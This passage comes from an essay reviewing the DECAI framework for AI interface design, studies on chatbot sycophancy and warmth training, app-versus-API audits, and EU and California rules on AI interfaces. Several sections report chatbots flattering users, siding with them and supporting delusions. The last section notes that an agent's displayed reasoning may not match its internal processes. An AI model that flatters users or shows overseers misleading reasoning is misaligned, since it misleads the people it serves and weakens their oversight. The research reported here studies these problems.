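Tests with scripted accounts cannot show whether people find the button. The closest evidence comes from YouTube. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44% did not know a "Not interested" button existed. Among those who did, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of the whole sample. When the researchers tested the button with scripted accounts, pressing it removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations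 from the homepage on average, but had little effect on the suggestions beside a playing video. Not knowing about the button is thus common on YouTube, but 44% is less than the "most users" in the TikTok hypothesis. A direct test would move the button and observe what people do, which none of these studies did.

### Where the model is incomplete

DECAI has no equation for the user's response. One function determines what appears on the screen and another determines what the interface records, but none describes how a person who sees `O_actuated` produces `I`. The feed example therefore needed invented values for v and n. The user's condition, `C(user)`, appears in none of the equations. In the workshop version, Ibrahim and colleagues write the affordance as a function of the design feature alone, although in Davis's theory it also depends on the user.

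Mathematical models of recommendation systems do include such a function. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023), a user's next opinion depends on the user's initial opinion, current opinion and latest recommendation, with a set weight for each. The recommender doesn't receive the user's opinion, only a reward such as clicks, which is higher when the recommendation is close to that opinion. Researchers can use such equations to calculate the long-term effect of repeated recommendations. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes an earlier model by Rossi and colleagues, in which recommendations made one simulated user's opinions more extreme, which in turn increased engagement.

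Such results depend on the chosen formula, which real people may not follow. The 2023 model also has no interface between its user and recommender. A researcher could combine the interface from DECAI with the user from an opinion model, then estimate the user component from experiments.

DECAI's objective is also hard to reconcile with its diagram. A thermostat has a target temperature and a thermometer that measures the actual temperature. The AI system's stated target is least harm, but the interface collects likes, viewing times and typed questions, none of which measures harm directly. A company may instead build its feed to increase engagement. For that company, growth in a harmful topic from 10% to 43% of the feed would be a success if viewers stayed longer, and the feedback that Ibrahim and colleagues call reinforcing would be working as the company intended.

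Minimizing harm makes more sense as the goal of the person assessing the system. The control loop in Basir's *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) fits this reading better. In it, governing institutions act as the supervising controller and try to control the AI system together with its users. DECAI describes the interface in more detail, but Basir's loop makes it clearer who is supposed to pursue the objective.

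DECAI mostly produces questions. In the medical case, for instance, Ibrahim and colleagues ask both whether people come to see a chatbot as more mechanical and whether they come to see it as more human, so neither result would count against the model. That is acceptable at the hypothesis stage. For later tests, the researchers recommend online experiments and long-term studies, and acknowledge that isolating the effect of one feature is difficult and costly.

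Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia expect that if the user's condition stays the same and nobody intervenes, an affordance will grow stronger in the same direction, at least for some time, so a design that encourages an action may come to demand it. By that reasoning, a button that discourages people from rejecting videos should come closer to refusing that action. But in the case study they also ask whether the obstacle weakens as frustrated viewers go looking for the button. The model gives no rule for deciding which will happen, so researchers would have to follow users over time to find out.

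### What changes over weeks

In 2026, Ibrahim and Rocher published such a study with Hafner and other colleagues. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* reports five experiments on sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user. The longest followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. One group had no chatbot, and the others held 12 conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the experiment tested agreement where it was most likely to do harm.

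People felt more understood by the agreeable chatbot than by the neutral one from the start. This feeling grew over the three weeks in both groups, but more slowly with the neutral chatbot. The researchers erased the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot could not have learned about anyone from one session to the next. In DECAI's terms, `α` was zero between sessions, but the experience still changed. The change took place in the user, and DECAI has no equation for the user.

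The other effects were small. The researchers report them as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

| Outcome, agreeable against neutral chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19) |
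| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of seven (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (d = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (d = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (d = 0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference (d = 0.06) |

The drop in social satisfaction deserves some caution because the researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, outside their four main outcomes. Where people would go for advice was one of those four, but the shift appeared early and then persisted rather than building up week by week. Weak social networks, agreeable personalities and high prior trust in AI advice did not change the main results, so the study does not support the idea that the effects fall mainly on isolated or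 trusting users.

Three shorter experiments help explain the pattern. In one, with 228 people, those asked about a close friend or relative valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths more than those asked about an AI system did. In another, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. The agreeable version provided more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73) than the neutral version, but was no more informative. In the third, with 592 people, those who had a single conversation with the agreeable version expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26).

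In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose the one they would most want to continue with. The agreeable chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. This is relevant to the problem of DECAI's objective because a company that tuned its chatbot to choices like these would make it more sycophantic, regardless of the effect on users' social lives.

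These experiments, though, are indirect evidence for the 2024 argument about interfaces. Every version ran on GPT-4o, and Ibrahim and colleagues changed the instructions and processing that shaped its replies, but not the layout. They tested how a chatbot's words affect people, and changing a button or typing indicator might have had no such effect.

People's feelings changed differently in a larger trial. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five levels of "relationship-seeking", from cold and formal to warm and personal. On a 100-point scale, people at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the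 twentieth session the gap was four points.

Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the conversations rose by about two points a week, and faster with the warmer versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Appeal thus faded in the trial as attachment grew. A single action intensity that rises or falls over time cannot describe both changes, so an evaluator using `A(d,t)` would need to track at least two responses. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version rather than the warmest. After four weeks, the warmer versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

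The two trials had conflicting results on whether participants felt more understood over time. The feeling grew in the American study, but Kirk and colleagues found that a broader measure, which included feeling connected to the AI, fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions. The trials used different models and questions, and some of the British participants discussed government policy instead of their own lives. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so neither result supports a general rule about how the feeling develops.

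Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations, which comes close to switching DECAI's feedback loop on and off. People rated the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points), but it had no effect on how engaging or helpful people found it, or on their health. Over four weeks, adaptation between sessions mattered less than the paper's emphasis on feedback loops would suggest, at least for a chatbot. The effect may be different for a video feed that selects every item from past behaviour.

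Memory also makes adaptation hard to study alone, because a chatbot that remembers people is both more personal and more adaptive. The design of *Tailored to you* (2026) can help separate the two. Over five days of conversations about relationships, one group's chatbot received a growing summary of past sessions, another's received the same summary of an initial questionnaire every day, and a third's received no personal information. Comparing the growing summary with the fixed one comes closer to isolating adaptation.

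Trials that vary the interface are rarer. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks. They found no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This negative result is useful because DECAI would lead an evaluator to suspect cues like a human-sounding voice of causing harm, although an average across all users could hide harm to a few.

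People who used the chatbot more fared worse, whichever version they had. Because participants chose how much to use it, the trial cannot show whether heavy use made them lonelier or whether people who were already lonelier used it more.

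## The case for auditing and regulating design

Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia spread their case for auditing and regulating design across their 2024 paper, mostly in the introduction and discussion. The argument has six steps when put in order, and readers have to fill in parts of it.

| Step | Basis in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|
| 1. Most people use AI through an interface. | Stated |
| 2. An interface can change what people believe and do while the model stays the same. | Stated |
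| 3. Common audits test only the model. | Stated, with three examples |
| 4. Those audits therefore miss harms. | Partly inferred: the paper says that they leave the interface out |
| 5. AI law reaches interfaces only indirectly, and a company can put a required disclosure where few people see it. | Stated |
| 6. Audits and rules should therefore cover design. | Stated for audits, inferred for rules |

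Ibrahim and colleagues discuss regulation in only six sentences. They note that EU and US law already addresses dark patterns, and hope that their work will help people gather evidence about AI interfaces. They do not propose a rule or say which designs a law should prohibit.

The first step of the argument is well supported. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, report that ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users. The claims about influence and missed harms need more evidence.

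### Same model, different description

The paper's clearest evidence that interfaces influence users is the 2023 priming experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues. They told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot had no motives, cared about its users, or was manipulative, and then had them talk to it. Some people in each group talked to GPT-3, a language model, and others to a rule-based program in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. Among people using the same system, only the description differed.

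Among people told that the chatbot cared, 88% believed the description, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. People who thought the chatbot cared rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, and the description had a larger effect with GPT-3 than with the simpler program. The researchers also saw signs of a feedback loop, in which a person's belief shaped the conversation and the conversation strengthened the belief.

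This is good evidence that a few words on a screen can change how people see the same model. But the experiment measured impressions after a single session, and thinking that a chatbot cares is not in itself a harm. GPT-3 also dates from 2020, so the effect may be larger or smaller with current chatbots.

Later results are mixed. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Liao and Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no general rise in trust from humanlike design, and Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of a chatbot's voice on loneliness or dependence. So an interface can change people, but auditors have to find out which of its features do.

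### What a test of the model leaves out

Researchers usually test a chatbot through its API, which lets software send prompts directly to the model. Two audits published in 2026 compared the API with the public app.

Wang and colleagues put the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API, repeating each question five times. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often (96.9% against 94.8%). Some rankings also changed. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% against 93.9%).

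The app and the API differed most on sycophancy. The researchers showed each system a personal dispute told from one side, then a version with the moral positions reversed, and counted how often it sided with the storyteller both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 points more often in the app, so an auditor who used only the API would have greatly underestimated the problem.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. Research assistants rated the replies for flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of this behaviour through the API as in the app. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app was worse. Each model had only 14 conversations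 per access route, and the raters agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

These audits support the claim that testing a model does not show how the product behaves. They also complicate the claim that such tests miss harms, because an API test can exaggerate a harm too. They provide little evidence about interface design, since Wang and colleagues turned off memory and stripped the formatting from replies before scoring them, and neither audit included a human user. The likely causes of the gaps between app and API results are hidden instructions, filters and the routing of requests between models. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each app and API ran the same version of a model. When they added the apps' presumed hidden instructions to the API, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4.

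In a medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, including Rocher, language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) cites the experiment as a case in which excellent benchmark performance did not carry over to users. A benchmark would have missed that failure, although the experiment does not show that a different interface would have prevented it.

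De Miguel Velazquez also reports that 69% of real-world AI harms occur in interactions between people and AI, while fewer than 10% of safety evaluations in 2024 covered such harms. The 2024 evaluation figure is cited to a paper from 2023. The two percentages also come from different bodies of work, so they suggest an imbalance but do not measure it.

### Where the model ends

The strongest objection to the 2024 argument is that it depends on separating the model from the interface, and in a chatbot the two are barely separate. Ibrahim and colleagues list humanlike language among a chatbot's design features, along with its profile picture and typing indicator. A company can remove a typing indicator without retraining the model, but a chatbot's way of speaking comes largely from training. If that way of speaking counts as part of the interface, changing the interface often means changing the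 model, and an auditor can no longer vary one while keeping the other fixed.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) show in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that changing how a model speaks can change much else about its behavior. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies and compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions.

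| Question set | What it tests | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| MASK Disinformation | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task, and warmth training raised them by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 12.1 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above the paper's average for plain questions.

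To test whether training itself caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Except for the smallest model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

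The study supports the 2024 argument because it shows that a decision about style caused harm that routine tests would miss. But it also weakens the argument, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that harm by testing models without an app or users, using questions closer to those a troubled person might ask. For this kind of harm, better model tests may be more useful than auditing the interface.

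The same researchers also used a system prompt, a hidden instruction that a company can rewrite without retraining the model, to tell models to be warm. This had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. System prompts are hard to classify as either product design or model behavior, since they are part of the product but affect the model's output.

In their 2026 sycophancy paper, Ibrahim and colleagues expect prevention to depend "primarily on model-side mitigations", partly because most people who could choose between styles chose the agreeable one. Their experiments, all run on one model, do not test this expectation. They leave two interface changes, warnings and prompts for reflection, for future work.

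The later work seems to revise the argument as it applies to chatbots, rather than fit with it. Widening "design" to include training would reconcile the papers, and the 2024 list of features allows it, but auditors would not know what to inspect if the word covered a button, a hidden instruction and a training set. The original argument holds up well for video feeds, because TikTok's "not interested" button is separate from the algorithm that picks the videos. An audit of a chatbot has to cover the words and the screen together. A regulator could avoid having to separate the layers by setting requirements for the finished product and letting the company work out which one to change.

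### Testing a design

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest starting with a heuristic review, in which specialists check an interface against a list of principles, or a think-aloud study, in which people describe their thoughts as they use it. Researchers can use either method to identify a feature worth testing, such as a typing indicator. They would then compare versions with and without the feature in an online experiment, and follow users for longer to see whether any effect lasts.

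A standard formula shows the scale of the difficulty and cost that they concede. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each group:

`n = 15.7 / d²`

Here `d` is Cohen's d. Detecting an effect of 0.2, about the size of some results in the three-week sycophancy experiment, requires about 390 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570. One small cue may well have a smaller effect than a chatbot's overall manner, and a real interface has many cues whose effects can interact.

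Researchers also need a neutral version for comparison. In the sycophancy experiments, GPT-4o was too agreeable to serve as one even without instructions to take the user's side, so Ibrahim and colleagues added a second step that removed validating language from its replies. The measured effect of sycophancy therefore depends partly on how they built the neutral chatbot.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, propose a broader programme. They criticise current evaluations for judging single replies, assuming one universal user, and measuring what a model can do instead of how it affects people. Their example is a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months and could grow dependent on it even if every reply passes a safety test.

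They ask evaluators to start with a realistic scenario that specifies what the user wants and how the user works with the AI. Evaluators then describe how the model's behaviour could cause a change in the person, such as a shift in belief, mood or reliance, and measure that change. Finally, they decide how people will take part. Logs of real conversations show ordinary use on a large scale, experiments with live participants give more control, and simulated users cost less. The 2026 position paper *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* makes the related argument that static, simulated tests of chatbots that adapt to each user can miss harms that develop with a user's history.

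Evaluators in this programme mostly vary the model's behaviour and pay much less attention to the interface than the paper on design patterns did. Once an experiment has linked a pattern of language to an effect on people, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, evaluators can save money by testing only for the pattern. They would have to repeat the test often, because a model's behaviour can change within months. Kirgis and colleagues compared tests of ChatGPT-5's API from August and October 2025 and found that harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, but that the balance had reversed by October.

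### What the law covers in December 2026

Governments already regulate interfaces outside AI. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, list unsubscribe buttons in marketing emails, access for people with disabilities, and privacy consent controls. The complaint that AI law reaches design only indirectly was fairer in April 2024, before the EU's AI Act came into force, than it is now.

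Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule fits a video feed better than a chatbot, because the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot does not obviously do that. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, breached the Act.

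The AI Act covers chatbots, but its ban on manipulation has a high threshold. Article 5 prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The 2024 paper's definition is based only on outcomes and would cover far more. A pop-up with a prominent "Keep chatting" button would probably not breach Article 5.

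The Act comes closer to the 2024 paper's recommendations on disclosure. Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and distinguishable, and given no later than the first interaction. This leaves less room for hidden disclosures, although a single notice at the start seems to be enough even if the user returns every day for a year.

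The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of the remaining gaps, since the Commission intends it to address dark patterns and addictive design in consumer services. The Commission scheduled the proposal for the Act for the last quarter of 2026, so it does not yet bind any company.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break.

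The evidence for such reminders is thin. Labels do have some effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people saw an AI system as more humanlike when nobody had disclosed its use, and the sycophancy paper cites a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which an AI label made people feel less heard. But the participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and humanlike design still made it seem more human. Attachment also grew during Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, which people had joined to talk to a chatbot. Reminders correct mistakes about what a chatbot is, but many attached users already know what it is. None of these studies tested a notice repeated every three hours. McVerry reports Liao and Sundar's finding that tools for verifying a chatbot's information can make users more sceptical, which suggests another remedy.

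Courts have begun to consider design as well. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, arguing among other things that the app was a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the design was defective. The judge's distinction is as hard to apply to a chatbot as the distinction between model and interface. A missing age check is clearly a design issue, but a character's declaration of love to a teenager is both a design decision and an expression.

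Feng and colleagues would extend interface rules to AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with limited supervision. From 22 existing systems they drew six features that a regulator could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it
- a mode that requires the user to watch while the agent handles sensitive information
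- rules that the user can set for the agent
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit
- a display showing whether the agent is confined to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and whether the sandbox is intact

Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia would start with features that companies have little commercial reason to offer, such as the sandbox display. They also suggest regulating how many clicks it takes to reach the memory controls, a kind of rule that would apply equally well to TikTok's hidden button.

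This proposal makes good use of the unclear boundary between the interface and the underlying system. A company cannot honestly show that a sandbox is intact unless it monitors the sandbox, so a rule about what the interface displays forces a change in the system. The proposal's weakness is that a display can mislead. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's visible reasoning may not match its internal processes, and that users who are supposed to be watching may stop paying attention. They therefore want evaluators to check that each required feature works as intended, and researchers to test its effects on users in case it backfires.
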